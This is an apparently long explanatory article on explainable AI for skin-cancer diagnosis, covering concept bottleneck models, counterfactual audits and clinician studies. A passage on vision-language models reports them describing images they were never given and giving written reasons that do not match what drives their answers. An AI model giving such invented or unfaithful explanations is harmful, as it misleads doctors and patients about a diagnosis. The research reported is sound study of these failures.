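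Because of leakage, even an accurate correction by the doctor could make the diagnosis worse. If she replaces 0.97 with "present", she may erase information that the last step was using. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for this problem on everyday photographs. Replacing a model's findings with the true ones should not lower its accuracy, and a model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should do no better than chance when they are shuffled. The paper's own model passed, but an established model that uses graded scores leaked strongly.

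Some kinds of leakage may be less harmful than others. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes scores that carry extra information about other concepts from scores that carry extra information about the final answer. If the score for streaks also reflects an atypical pigment network, the dermatologist still gets a list of real signs, though a slightly muddled one, but if it reflects the diagnosis, the list may have little to do with how the model reached that diagnosis.

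The simplest protection is to pass on only yes-or-no findings, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes as an improvised bottleneck. The Heidelberg rule does this by counting criteria, so a difference between 0.91 and 0.97 cannot affect its diagnosis. But the annotators knew the diagnosis, and the rule can't remove any influence this had on their labels.

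### When different diseases have the same description

A concept model also cannot distinguish two lesions that have the same list of findings. If ten lesions are all "brown and flat", and six are nevi and four melanomas, the best it can do is call all ten nevi and get four wrong.

Huang, Li and Lin (2026), in *DermKG*, calculated this limit for 3,230 photographs of 113 skin diseases, which dermatologists had labelled with 48 concepts. The labels produced only 813 different descriptions, and 11% of the photographs shared the same one, "plaque" with "erythema" (a raised patch with redness). Even with every concept correct, a program using only these descriptions could name the right disease at most 38.9% of the time. For nine broad categories the limit was 77.6%, but a program that always answered "inflammatory" would be right 65.1% of the time.

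Twenty-nine of the diseases had the same typical concepts as at least one other disease. One such pair was malignant melanoma and superficial spreading melanoma, though this overlap is less of a problem because the second is a type of the first. The 48 concepts come from general dermatology and describe ordinary photographs. A dermoscopic list made for separating melanomas from nevi should do better at that task, but finding out how much better would require a similar calculation.

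A longer list could raise the limit, though it would need more expert labels and give the doctor more to check. Many of the existing concepts also overlap. Wermelinger and colleagues could drop between eight and 18 of their 48 concepts without a detectable loss of accuracy, depending on how accuracy was measured.

### Does readability cost accuracy?

Chanda and colleagues' comparison shows that a model can list criteria and still perform about as well as a plain network. They say their results refute the assumption, which developers often make, that an interpretable model must be less accurate. But with 200 test lesions, the margin of error on each result was more than five percentage points either way, so the study could easily have missed a small loss of accuracy.

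Whether a bottleneck reduces accuracy also depends on the task. Koh and colleagues found no loss of accuracy on knee X-rays, where radiologists already use the ten findings to decide the grade. On bird pictures, an ordinary network misidentified 17.5%, while a bottleneck model whose last step was trained on true concepts misidentified 24.0%. Training both parts together reduced this to 19.9%, but that method leaked information in the knee experiment, so some of the recovered accuracy may have come from information that the concept names do not describe.

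Across skin diseases in general, programs do seem to classify less well when limited to concepts. Wermelinger and colleagues compared a program that received only the 48 concepts with one that received the internal numbers of a large image network. The AUC, averaged over nine categories, was 0.856 with the concepts and 0.891 with the network's numbers. The gap might be smaller with better concept labels, since many of theirs came from incomplete captions.

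For melanoma, the evidence so far suggests that tying a network to dermatologists' criteria reduces its accuracy only slightly, if at all, when the list of criteria is good. There could still be a loss that tests against today's networks do not reveal. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that tying their system to human criteria keeps it from using any patterns that dermatologists have not noticed, but they accept this because a doctor can verify familiar criteria.

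### How close is this to an expert system?

The two stages of diagnosis, finding the features and weighing them, fall to different parties in different systems:

| System | Finds the features | Weighs them |
|---|---|---|
| ABCD rule by hand | Doctor | Fixed sum |
| Binder's 1994 network | Doctor | Neural network |
| Ordinary image network | Neural network, without names | Neural network |
| Heidelberg system | Neural network, with names | Count of criteria |

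The Heidelberg system's last step is to diagnose melanoma if a lesion has at least two melanoma criteria, a rule that would fit easily into an expert system. A doctor can follow this rule, dispute it, or work out in her head whether the diagnosis would change without one of the criteria. As with MYCIN's rules, she has to look elsewhere for why grey patterns count towards melanoma, but she can at least ask a specialist to defend the claim.

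A doctor who used MYCIN's HOW command could trace a conclusion back to a fact she had typed in herself, whereas in the Heidelberg system she can trace it only to "grey patterns present", which is itself the output of a neural network. If surgical ink had caused that finding, the system would still apply its rule correctly, but the diagnosis could be wrong. Koh and colleagues warn that a model can also score well at detecting concepts while relying on shortcuts.

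This opaque step also produced most of the errors in the knee experiment. The typical error was 0.16 of a grade when Margeloiu and colleagues gave the last step the true findings, and 0.44 when they gave the same last step the network's findings.

The dermatologist can partly make up for this by looking for grey patterns through her own lens. This works best for a doctor who knows the criteria well, and she may need the program least. A GP who has never learned to recognise grey patterns can read the rule and see the outline on the screen, but has to trust the network about what is inside the outline.

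## Do similar cases, altered images or written reasons explain a verdict?

Some programs explain a diagnosis by showing similar lesions that pathologists have already diagnosed, because a GP who has never learned to recognise grey patterns can still compare two pictures. Others alter the image being diagnosed until the diagnosis changes, and the newest generate written reasons.

### Showing similar cases

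To find similar lesions, the software runs a collection of labelled images through the network and stores the numbers that one of its last layers produces for each. It does the same with the photograph of the mole on the woman's calf, then displays the images whose numbers are closest. Suppose the layer has only two numbers:

| Image | First number | Second number | Distance from the woman's mole |
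|---|---|---|---|
| The woman's mole | 3 | 4 | |
| Lesion A, a nevus | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Lesion B, a melanoma | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The software displays lesion B. The numbers are unlabelled, so the dermatologist cannot tell why B matched. If the first number responded to streaks and the second to how pink the picture is, B would match because of the lighting. A dermatologist would probably have chosen lesion A, which has the same number for streaks as the woman's mole.

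The two numbers also count equally in the distance, although the network's last step gives each its own weight. If the second number's weight is close to zero, B resembles the woman's mole in a way that hardly affected the diagnosis.

Similar cases can be useful as evidence. If pathologists found melanoma in eight of the ten closest lesions, and the collection resembles the dermatologist's patients, she has some reason to worry regardless of what the network responded to. But matching lesions can have different diagnoses. Rahman and colleagues cite a result that 30.3% of the images in Derm7pt share all seven checklist findings with an image that has a different diagnosis.

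Prototype networks make the comparison part of the diagnosis. During training, such a network learns a set of prototypes, each tied to a small patch of a training image. It compares every part of a new image with every prototype, keeps the best match for each, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. The doctor sees pairs of patches, with the message that this part of the mole looks like that part of a known melanoma. Here are invented figures for the woman's mole:

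| Prototype | Best similarity | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch from a melanoma | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Patch from another melanoma | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Patch from a nevus | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Total | | | 1.6 |

The dermatologist can follow this sum, and the similarities do produce the score. But the 0.9 comes from the network's unnamed features. Both patches may contain streaks, yet match because of their colour or a hair across each. A developer can test for colour by changing only the tint of the woman's picture and recalculating the similarity. If it falls from 0.9 to 0.4, the network was matching colour as well as, or instead of, streaks.

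### Changing the picture until the diagnosis changes

A counterfactual image applies the same idea to the whole diagnosis. Software alters the picture until the classifier's output changes, and a person looks for the difference. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used such images to audit five skin classifiers in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023). Two were phone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. DeepDerm is a reproduction of the 2017 Stanford network, and ModelDerm is an academic program, a later version of which was approved for sale in Europe. The fifth used three networks to imitate the 90-network competition winner that German hospitals later tested as ADAE.

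For each classifier, the team trained image generators, networks that redraw a picture, to meet three conditions. Another network, which was being trained to detect generated pictures, had to classify the altered picture as real. The classifier had to give it a chosen score, for example below 10% or above 90%. And when the generator redrew the altered picture with the original score as the target, the result had to be close to the original picture, which discouraged needless changes.

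The method's earlier version could give misleading explanations. It pushed each altered picture to resemble real pictures with the same score, so it could add features that tended to accompany a high score without affecting it. DeGrave and colleagues required only that the picture look like a real skin image, so nothing pushed the generator to change features that did not affect the classifier.

Each lesion had one version that the classifier rated benign and another that it rated malignant. For each classifier, two dermatologists compared these pairs for 100 dermoscopy images and 92 ordinary photographs. They did not know which classifier they were examining or how it had rated each version. They first chose the version that looked more like melanoma, then listed the differences in their own words. The team later grouped these descriptions into a menu, but the dermatologists could still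 add new ones.

| Feature | Usual effect on the classifiers | Do dermatologists use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | More malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopy images | Yes |
| Atypical pigment network | More malignant for DeepDerm and both apps, on dermoscopy images | Yes |
| More colours in the lesion | More malignant | Yes |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | More benign on dermoscopy images, sometimes more malignant on photographs | No |
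| Grooves in the surrounding skin | More benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm | No |
| Pinker picture | More benign for DeepDerm, more malignant for Scanoma | No |

The dermatologists noted a change in the lesion's darkness in most pairs, more often than any other change. So the classifiers responded to medically sound features, but also to the texture of the background skin and the picture's colour balance. Hair and grooves may carry indirect information, such as the lesion's location on the body or the patient's age. Colour balance depends on the lighting and the camera, so its use is hard to defend in the same way.

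DeGrave and colleagues separately confirmed the effect of colour by tinting 20,260 dermoscopy images. A pinker tint lowered DeepDerm's malignancy score by up to 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, and raised Scanoma's. They think heat maps would have missed most of the features they found, because many overlap or spread across the image.

In ordinary photographs, the second most common difference was in the background skin, which was always darker in the malignant version. The pictures could not show whether the classifiers were responding to skin tone, shadow or camera exposure. A bias towards calling darker skin malignant would cause false alarms, so it doesn't explain why DeepDerm and ModelDerm missed so many cancers on dark skin in the tests by Daneshjou and colleagues.

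A single pair of images can be hard to interpret. ModelDerm wrongly called one melanoma benign but called an altered version malignant. The altered version had a paler lesion, with more redness and less hair around it. A dermatologist would not normally consider a paler lesion more suspicious, but all three features changed together, so the pair cannot show which changes were needed to alter the verdict. DeGrave and colleagues tested colour by itself because software can shift it precisely. They had no reliable way to add or remove most other features, such as a pigment network, without changing something else.

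The audit also depended on what two dermatologists could see and name. A subtle change might strongly affect a classifier without either of them noticing it, so how often they recorded a feature is only a rough guide to its importance. Agreement with the dermatologists was not a sign of accuracy, since Scanoma agreed with them most closely about which version looked malignant but other classifiers diagnosed more accurately.

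### Naming features automatically

The dermatologists needed about half an hour for every 20 pairs. Members of the same team developed MONET, a program that can label images with medical concepts much faster. They trained it on 105,550 skin images paired with text from the medical literature (Kim, Gadgil and colleagues, 2023, *Fostering transparent medical image AI via an image-text foundation model*).

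MONET builds on CLIP, a network trained to convert pictures and phrases into lists of numbers that are similar when a picture and a phrase belong together. MONET scores a lesion for a blue-whitish veil by comparing the picture's numbers with those for the phrase. Developers could, for instance, score a whole collection of images for hair and check whether a classifier makes more mistakes on hairy skin. Dermatologists who checked MONET's labels found them accurate, and MONET did better than programs trained on images with existing concept labels.

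*Data Alignment for Zero-Shot Concept Generation in Dermatology AI* (2024) criticises the training text because academic captions use medical terms that do not match the internet captions from which CLIP originally learned. Even with better captions, MONET's score would describe only the picture, so it could show that the woman's mole has a veil but not that another program's diagnosis depended on the veil.

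### Testing an audit on classifiers with known targets

Except for the effect of colour, DeGrave and colleagues could not check their findings against a known answer, because nobody knew what the five classifiers relied on. In November 2026, Rahman and colleagues tested their own audit on classifiers they had trained to detect a single sign, such as a veil, instead of melanoma. If the audit worked, making that sign stronger in the generated images should have changed the classifier's score more than changing any other sign.

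The team wrote the pass mark into its code before the first run. The audit had to identify the right sign for each classifier in at least three of four sets of images. It succeeded in all four sets for a classifier trained on pigmentation but failed in all four for one trained on veils, so the audit was not valid under this rule.

The team traced the failure to the veil classifier. They had trained it to separate the quarter of images with the highest veil scores from the quarter with the lowest, but almost no images had veils. Only 41 of 33,126 scored 0.5 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. The two groups therefore differed much more in their blood vessels and pigment networks than in their veils. The classifier apparently learned these other differences. This showed up in the audit, where turning up the blood vessels raised the classifier's score about four times as much as turning up the veil.

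TCAV, which finds concepts as directions in a network's internal numbers, passed the veil test that the audit had failed. But its results matched the classifier's only because its example images and the classifier's training images came from the same misleading labels.

For a fairer test, the team paired images that differed strongly in one sign but were similar in the other six and had the same melanoma label. They trained 16 new classifiers on these pairs, four each for pigment network, blood vessels, pigmentation and regression.

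| Classifiers | Altered images found the target | TCAV found the target |
|---|---|---|
| Veil classifier from the first test | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Matched classifiers | 16 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
| Matched classifiers with labels from a second program | 12 of 12 | Not tested |

Four of TCAV's five failures were on vision transformers. Using a single program to label the images for both the generator and the first 16 classifiers was a possible flaw, so the team also used labels from a second program. With the new labels, they found too few pairs to test regression.

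The score of 16 out of 16 is weaker evidence than 16 independent successes would be. The classifiers cover only four signs, and the four classifiers for each sign learned from the same pairs, so their results are not independent. The team also designed the matched test after the first test had failed, though before seeing the matched test's results. None of the matched tests covered veils, streaks, or dots and globules.

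The team also trained 18 classifiers on shuffled melanoma labels, from which they could learn nothing useful about melanoma. Strengthening a sign in the image still produced a statistically significant rise in their scores in 13% of tests, and 11 of the 18 responded most to pigmentation. The real melanoma classifiers differed mainly in how strongly they responded. Their average response to pigmentation was about four times as large, after adjusting for how widely each classifier's scores normally varied.

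Suppose a program shows the dermatologist a darker version of the woman's mole, along with a higher melanoma score. A classifier that had learned nothing about melanoma could also score the darker image higher. To interpret the increase, the dermatologist would need to know how its size compares with the increases from such classifiers, and whether the generator changed anything besides the darkness. A developer can find this out by testing many images and classifiers, but a doctor cannot learn it from one altered picture.

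### Reasons in sentences

Vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and reply in text, can give reasons that read like a dermatologist's notes. A model might describe an asymmetrical lesion with irregular streaks and a blue-whitish veil, and conclude that it is probably a melanoma. This explanation is faithful only if the description comes from the picture and the diagnosis depends on the description. Researchers have tested these two conditions separately.

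In *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the first link with MedGemma, a medical model from Google. They covered the main lesion in 200 skin images and asked for a diagnosis. MedGemma still diagnosed 88% of them, usually as basal cell carcinoma. In one example, it misdiagnosed a melanoma as basal cell carcinoma, and gave the same diagnosis and explanation when the lesion was hidden. It also described a "pearly or waxy" lesion, typical of that cancer, in a picture of another disease with no such lesion.

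When the team instead asked MedGemma to describe the visible features before deciding, the model declined to diagnose 72% of the covered lesions, up from 12%, but still diagnosed the rest. The team also reports that MedGemma mostly gave its own descriptions of uncovered lesions four or five points out of five.

A language model's description of a lesion may be least reliable on the details that matter most to a dermatologist. *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models* reports that language models generally described a lesion's symmetry better than they described specialist features such as streaks.

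Larger models have also described images they were never given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, about images without attaching any. On average, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time. The team also asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times to diagnose a missing skin photograph, and melanoma was among the common answers. If a patient's upload failed, the model could still give her a detailed and frightening description of a mole.

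These descriptions looked no different from descriptions of real images, so a doctor could not detect the problem by reading them. A model's confidence might not reveal it either. In *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (2026), medical models answered yes-or-no questions with an average confidence of about 0.79 when they had no image or only a black one, and 0.90 when they had an image chosen at random from other cases.

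A model that invents a description when there is no picture may still use a picture when it has one. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested this by swapping one patient's X-ray for another's. One model, LLaVA-Med, answered yes to every question whatever the X-ray showed. Three others changed about half of their correct answers when the opposite answer was correct for the new X-ray, so they used the image, though not consistently. One of these three, Gemma 4, declined to answer any question about whether a finding was present when it had no X-ray. The study did not test written reasons.

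*OpenMedReason* (2026) did score the reasons, and its results give some grounds for optimism. Replacing medical images with blank ones reduced the accuracy of five models by roughly 25%, but reduced the scores for their reasoning by 30% to 51%. Scores fell more for reasoning about what was visible than for general medical knowledge. The image therefore affected what the models wrote, and a checklist for each case exposed some of the invented detail.

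A model can also give the wrong reason for a correct answer. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) tested models on medical images of unusual anatomy. Most of the models that correctly called an image atypical did not name the actual abnormality as their reason. They also called most of the normal images atypical, so many of their correct answers probably came from a general tendency to call images atypical.

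*Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues, 2026) tested the second link by editing the reasoning that two models had written about radiology images. The researchers changed one clinical detail, for example from "present" to "absent", and checked whether the answer changed to match. When they inserted the edited text as if the model had just written it, the answer changed to match in 73.5% of cases for LLaVA-Med and 61.6% for MedGemma. When they presented the same text as outside evidence, the figures were 33.3% and 55.9%.

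The written reasoning often influenced the answer, but even in the more favourable version of the test, the answer did not follow the reasoning in roughly a quarter to two-fifths of cases. Changes between left and right had the least effect, which is worrying in medicine because where a surgeon cuts can depend on the side.

LLaVA-Med's results in the two radiology studies show why both links matter. In one study, its answers usually followed its written reasoning, but in the other they did not depend on the X-ray. A model like this could reason consistently from a description unrelated to the patient.

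A more direct test is to change the feature that the model gives as its reason. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) did this with 120 questions about everyday pictures. The software picked out the objects or features an explanation mentioned, edited them in the picture and asked the model the question again. The study found substantial gaps between the reasons models gave and what changed their answers.

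For the woman's mole, the software would remove the blue-whitish veil from the image, and the model would diagnose the altered version. If the model still diagnosed melanoma, the veil might not have mattered, or the streaks might have been enough without it. The test also requires a generator that can remove a veil without changing anything else. Rahman and colleagues' generator could not do this. Its controls for veils and streaks did not reliably change those signs more than its other controls did.

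## Do explanations improve doctors' decisions?

An explanation might help a doctor diagnose even if it isn't quite faithful to the program, and a faithful one might not help at all. Researchers therefore have to test explanations by having doctors diagnose lesions with and without them. They usually measure the doctors' accuracy, their confidence in their own diagnoses and their trust in the program, and less often whether they notice when the program is wrong. These measures don't always improve together. For example, a dermatologist can become surer of her diagnoses without being right more often.

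### The same moles three times

Chanda and colleagues tested their Heidelberg system with 116 clinicians, all but one of them dermatologists or dermatology residents. The system names the criteria behind its diagnosis and outlines them on the image. In each of three phases, held at least two weeks apart, the clinicians diagnosed 15 images: seven melanomas, seven nevi and one repeat. They worked without the system in the first phase, saw its diagnosis in the second, and saw both its diagnosis and explanation in the third. The team did not tell them that the lesions were the same each time.

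| | Alone | With diagnosis | With diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Confidence in own diagnosis (1–10) | | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Trust in the system's diagnosis (1–10) | | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Agreement with the system | | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the system was wrong | | 63.0% | 67.9% |

Of the 109 clinicians whose results alone and with the system's diagnosis could be compared, 77 improved with the diagnosis and 31 got worse. Another seven were left out of this comparison because they had joined from a pilot study that used other images. Adding the explanation raised accuracy by less than one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance. Of all 116 clinicians, 52 did better with the explanation than with the diagnosis alone, 34 did worse and 30 did the same.

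Confidence and trust rose by more than chance would explain. The team reports average increases of 12% in confidence and 18% in trust, but each rose by only about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The percentages are probably larger because they average the percentage change for each image, which counts a rise from 2 to 4 as 100% but a fall from 4 to 2 as only 50%.

The clinicians did not trust the system more when it had better evidence. The explanations described the evidence for each criterion as strong or weak, yet average trust was 6.95 when the system was certain and 6.96 when it was not. Trust depended far more on agreement, averaging 7.55 across the two phases with help when clinicians shared the system's diagnosis and 4.80 when they did not. For melanomas, they also tended to trust the system more when it named criteria they had chosen themselves in the first phase, although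 a system can name the expected criteria and still be wrong.

The rise in agreement with wrong diagnoses, from 63% to 67.9%, could also be due to chance. The margin of error runs from a fall of about one percentage point to a rise of about eleven, so explanations may have made no difference or may have misled clinicians noticeably more often. A large improvement in catching errors is unlikely. The estimate is imprecise partly because a system with 81% balanced accuracy makes only about three mistakes in 15 images.

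The system's 81% on the full set of test lesions is also well above the clinicians' 73.2%, so they would probably have scored higher by copying its diagnosis every time. But the scores don't show how many cancers the clinicians would have left in place. They could answer "nevus (excise)", which the team counted as wrong for a melanoma even though that answer would have led to its removal.

### A small gain in a second study

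A later experiment did find an improvement in accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists as they diagnosed 16 images each, half of them melanomas. The dermatologists first saw the images with an improved system's diagnosis alone, and at least two weeks later saw the same images with both its diagnosis and its explanation.

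Average balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Over 16 images, a gain of 2.8 points is roughly one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Among the 51 whose eyes the team tracked by webcam, accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.0%. Among the 25 who used an eye-tracking device, it rose from 84.0% to 86.3%, which was not statistically significant in so small a group.

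The team suggests several reasons why explanations helped this time. The new system was more accurate, it showed only the explanation it was most confident about, and the dermatologists did not have to rate their confidence or trust. The experiment can't separate these causes. The two studies may not conflict, since gains of 0.9 and 2.8 points are close given how uncertain both are.

Eye-tracking showed that dermatologists looked harder when they disagreed with the system. With explanations, their eyes rested on an average of 22.7 points per image when they disagreed and 16.7 when they agreed. Without explanations, the averages were 19.6 and 14.2. But in the cases where the system was wrong, the team found no significant difference between the phases with and without explanations. Eye movements also don't show whether a dermatologist was checking the explanation or looking for a reason to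 accept it.

Both studies share a design weakness: everyone saw the explanations last. By then the dermatologists had diagnosed the same images once or twice and had some practice with the system. The eye-tracking team cites research suggesting that doctors remember few of the medical images they have seen. This makes it less likely that the dermatologists recognised particular moles, but they may still have improved through practice or worked more carefully the second time. A better experiment would have half the dermatologists start with explanations, or have a comparison group see the system's diagnosis twice without explanations. If the comparison group also improved by 2.8 points, the improvement could not be credited to the explanations.

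The tasks were also much simpler than a consultation. Every lesion was either a melanoma or a nevus, about half were melanomas, and the dermatologists knew nothing about the patients. The commentary *Man, Machine, or Both?* points out that lesions in such studies have already been selected, cropped and confirmed, whereas a doctor's next patient may have something that looks nothing like the training images.

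### Which kind of help works?

*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest of these experiments on skin cancer, which compared different ways of presenting a network's output. The 302 participants, mostly dermatologists and residents, came from 41 countries. They chose among seven diagnoses for each dermoscopy image, first unaided and then with one of four kinds of help.

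| Help | Effect on accuracy | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| The network's probability for each diagnosis | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% | 4.6 seconds |
| The network's probability that the lesion was malignant | No improvement | 5.2 seconds |
| Similar images with known diagnoses | No improvement | 16.5 seconds |
| The share of earlier human raters who chose each diagnosis | Improved | 4.5 seconds |

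The probability of malignancy did not help because a doctor who knows that a lesion is probably malignant still has to decide which cancer it is. The probability might have been more useful if doctors had been deciding whether to cut the lesion out.

The similar images were the only form of help that resembled an explanation, and people opened fewer of them as the test went on. The software displayed the four closest matches for each of the seven diagnoses, so people couldn't count which diagnosis came up most often and had to compare up to 28 small pictures with the lesion.

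Similar images did much better in *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation*, where nine readers improved from 62.2% to 84.9%. The software retrieved six images for each lesion, and the most common diagnosis among the six was right 89% of the time. If the readers could see those diagnoses, the images could have worked as a prediction rather than an explanation, because readers could do well by following the majority without working out what the lesions had in common.

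Tschandl and colleagues also used heat maps for teaching. In their network's Grad-CAM maps, the surrounding skin had more weight when the network diagnosed pigmented actinic keratoses, which are growths caused by long-term sun damage. The skin around them is always sun-damaged too, so this was a medically sound clue, and the team suspected that people missed it by concentrating on the growth itself. After 189 medical students were taught to look for it, they recognised 47.3% of these growths, up from 32.5%. Their accuracy across all diagnoses rose from 55.2% to 59.1%. Some of this improvement could be due to practice, since the same students took the test before and after the teaching. But they could justify the clue medically and use it without the network.

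### Following a machine that is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it properly, even when other evidence contradicts it. To test for it, Tschandl and colleagues secretly altered some of the network's probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis ranked first. The 155 raters had a median gain of 9.5 percentage points with the genuine probabilities and a median loss of 6.3 with the altered ones. The faulty advice misled raters at every level of experience, including experts, even though they had all made their own diagnosis first.

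That experiment gave participants no reason for the wrong diagnosis, so it did not test whether an explanation would have kept them from being misled. In principle it could have, because a dermatologist who sees that the program has mistaken hairs for "irregular streaks" can ignore its advice.

But an explanation can also make wrong advice more convincing. It draws the dermatologist's attention to the features that support the program's diagnosis and away from reassuring signs elsewhere in the mole. Like a heat map, it encourages confirmation bias. A written explanation can also mislead because clear, knowledgeable prose from a colleague is normally a sign of a careful examination, but a language model can write equally good prose for a wrong diagnosis.

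Explanations that make doctors follow the program more often can raise average accuracy without helping them spot a single error. Suppose a dermatologist and a program disagree about 20 of 100 lesions, each of which is either a melanoma or a nevus. Without explanations she gives way in 40% of the disagreements, and with persuasive explanations in 80%, whether or not the program is right. This is how many more lesions she gets right, or wrong, than she would have on her own:

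| | She gives way in 40% | She gives way in 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Program right in 15 of the 20 | 4 more right | 8 more right |
| Program right in 5 of the 20 | 4 more wrong | 8 more wrong |

In the first row, persuasive explanations double her gain in accuracy, but also double the number of the program's mistakes she accepts, from two to four. This would look like a success in an experiment that measured only accuracy. The explanations double the harm in the second row, which could describe the same program at a clinic whose patients or cameras differ from those used to produce its training images.

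In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), Xu, Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern among lay people. Their two experiments, since published in *Nature Medicine*, included 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, the displays showed either a prediction with only its confidence, or a prediction with similar images, a heat map or an explanation written by a language model. The Japanese technology site TechFeed reports that the team assigned the displays at random, which avoids the fixed order of the Heidelberg studies.

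The lay people had to tell melanomas from nevi. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, reports that written explanations produced the largest gain in their accuracy, about 13%, when the program was right. The explanations reduced their accuracy when it was wrong. Experienced physicians coped much better with the program's errors and benefited from its help whether or not it was right. However, TechFeed reports that the physicians had to distinguish three non-cancerous conditions, including eczema and Lyme disease, from a rare skin lymphoma. Their resistance to bad advice might not extend to diagnosing moles.

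Xu and colleagues also found that both groups did worse on cases the program got wrong if they saw its suggestion before making their own diagnosis. A clinic could therefore ask doctors to record a diagnosis before the program displays one. This would reduce the problem but not remove it, since Tschandl's raters diagnosed first and were still misled.

Evidence from other parts of medicine is mixed. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, in which a deliberately biased program with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations did not help them recognise the bias. But the explanations may not have caused the drop in accuracy, because biased advice would presumably have misled many of the clinicians anyway.

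A more hopeful result comes from *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, which tested a program that recognises genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. With an explanation, users' confidence fell more when the program was wrong and rose more when it was right. A good explanation should have this effect, but the differences were small compared with their margins of error. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarises the wider research less favourably, reporting that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to a program's advice without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad.

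### Doctors who ignore good advice

Doctors can also make mistakes by trusting a program too little. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists in Germany to rate 24 lesions on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant. The dermatologists then saw a rating that supposedly came from a program with 80% accuracy, and could change their own. The team had made this advice wrong for five lesions and gave no explanations with it.

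The advice improved accuracy by only about one percentage point. In 1,384 cases a dermatologist was wrong at first and the advice was right, but the dermatologists corrected themselves in only 139 (10%). In 569 cases the dermatologist was right and the advice was wrong, and they gave up the right answer in 82 (14%). They kept a wrong answer despite good advice in 1,245 cases, about 15 times as often as bad advice misled them, partly because the advice was right far more often than it was wrong.

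An explanation that only made the program more persuasive could help doctors this sceptical. But dermatologists who reported more trust in the program were more likely to follow its mistakes as well as accept its corrections. To help doctors accept the corrections without following the mistakes, an explanation would have to make them trust the program more when it is right than when it is wrong. The Heidelberg clinicians' trust did not increase with the system's certainty.

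### Does experience matter?

Advice from a program helps inexperienced doctors most. Krakowski, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, combined the results of ten studies that compared clinicians with and without a network's help:

| | Sensitivity alone | Sensitivity with help | Specificity alone | Specificity with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 81.8% | 86.5% | 79.2% | 87.2% |
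| Residents and interns | 77.8% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 87.6% |
| Others, such as GPs, nurse practitioners and medical students | 66.3% | 79.3% | 70.1% | 80.9% |

In Tschandl's experiment, the least experienced raters changed 26% of their diagnoses after seeing the advice, and the most experienced changed 15%. The experts gained about 13 points on lesions they were unsure about and nothing when they were confident. The team concluded that a confident expert should ignore the program or not use it, but the team judged confidence by how quickly people answered, which is only a rough guide.

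Explanations may help experienced doctors more. In the 2024 Heidelberg study, clinicians with more dermoscopy experience tended to gain slightly more from the explanations. Those who rarely used a dermoscope did best of all with the plain diagnosis, and their accuracy fell the most when the explanation was added. A plausible reason is that doctors can check the program's criteria only if they already know them well.

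The evidence for this is weak, since the first study found only a slight link with experience and Chanda and colleagues found none in the eye-tracking study. The two studies also defined experience differently, the first by how often clinicians used dermoscopy and the second by how many years they had worked in dermatology.

### How often researchers test explanations on doctors

Most developers of explainable skin-cancer programs have never tested the explanations on the people meant to use them. In the 2022 review by Hauser and colleagues, only three of 37 studies evaluated people's performance and confidence when using the explanations. Krakowski and colleagues reviewed 12 studies of AI assistance, of which only two gave doctors any explanation, both times a set of similar images.

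Allen, Yawson and colleagues (2024) found 26 papers on explainable programs for skin cancer and classed eight as dealing with how people interact with the programs (*Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*). Not all eight measured doctors' decisions. One, for example, asked two dermatologists to compare five heat-map methods, and they preferred Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. The review relies on the 2024 Heidelberg study for the effect of explanations on dermatologists.

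The evidence is better for the programs' advice than for their explanations. Allen and colleagues found nine studies that compared dermatologists with and without a program's help, and accuracy improved in all nine. In one, dermatologists examined real patients, decided what to do, and then reconsidered after seeing the program's result. Unnecessary removals of harmless moles fell by 19.2%. The eye-tracking team says explanations also need testing in real clinics before anyone can conclude that they help more than a diagnosis alone.

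## What does opacity mean for consent, responsibility and the law?

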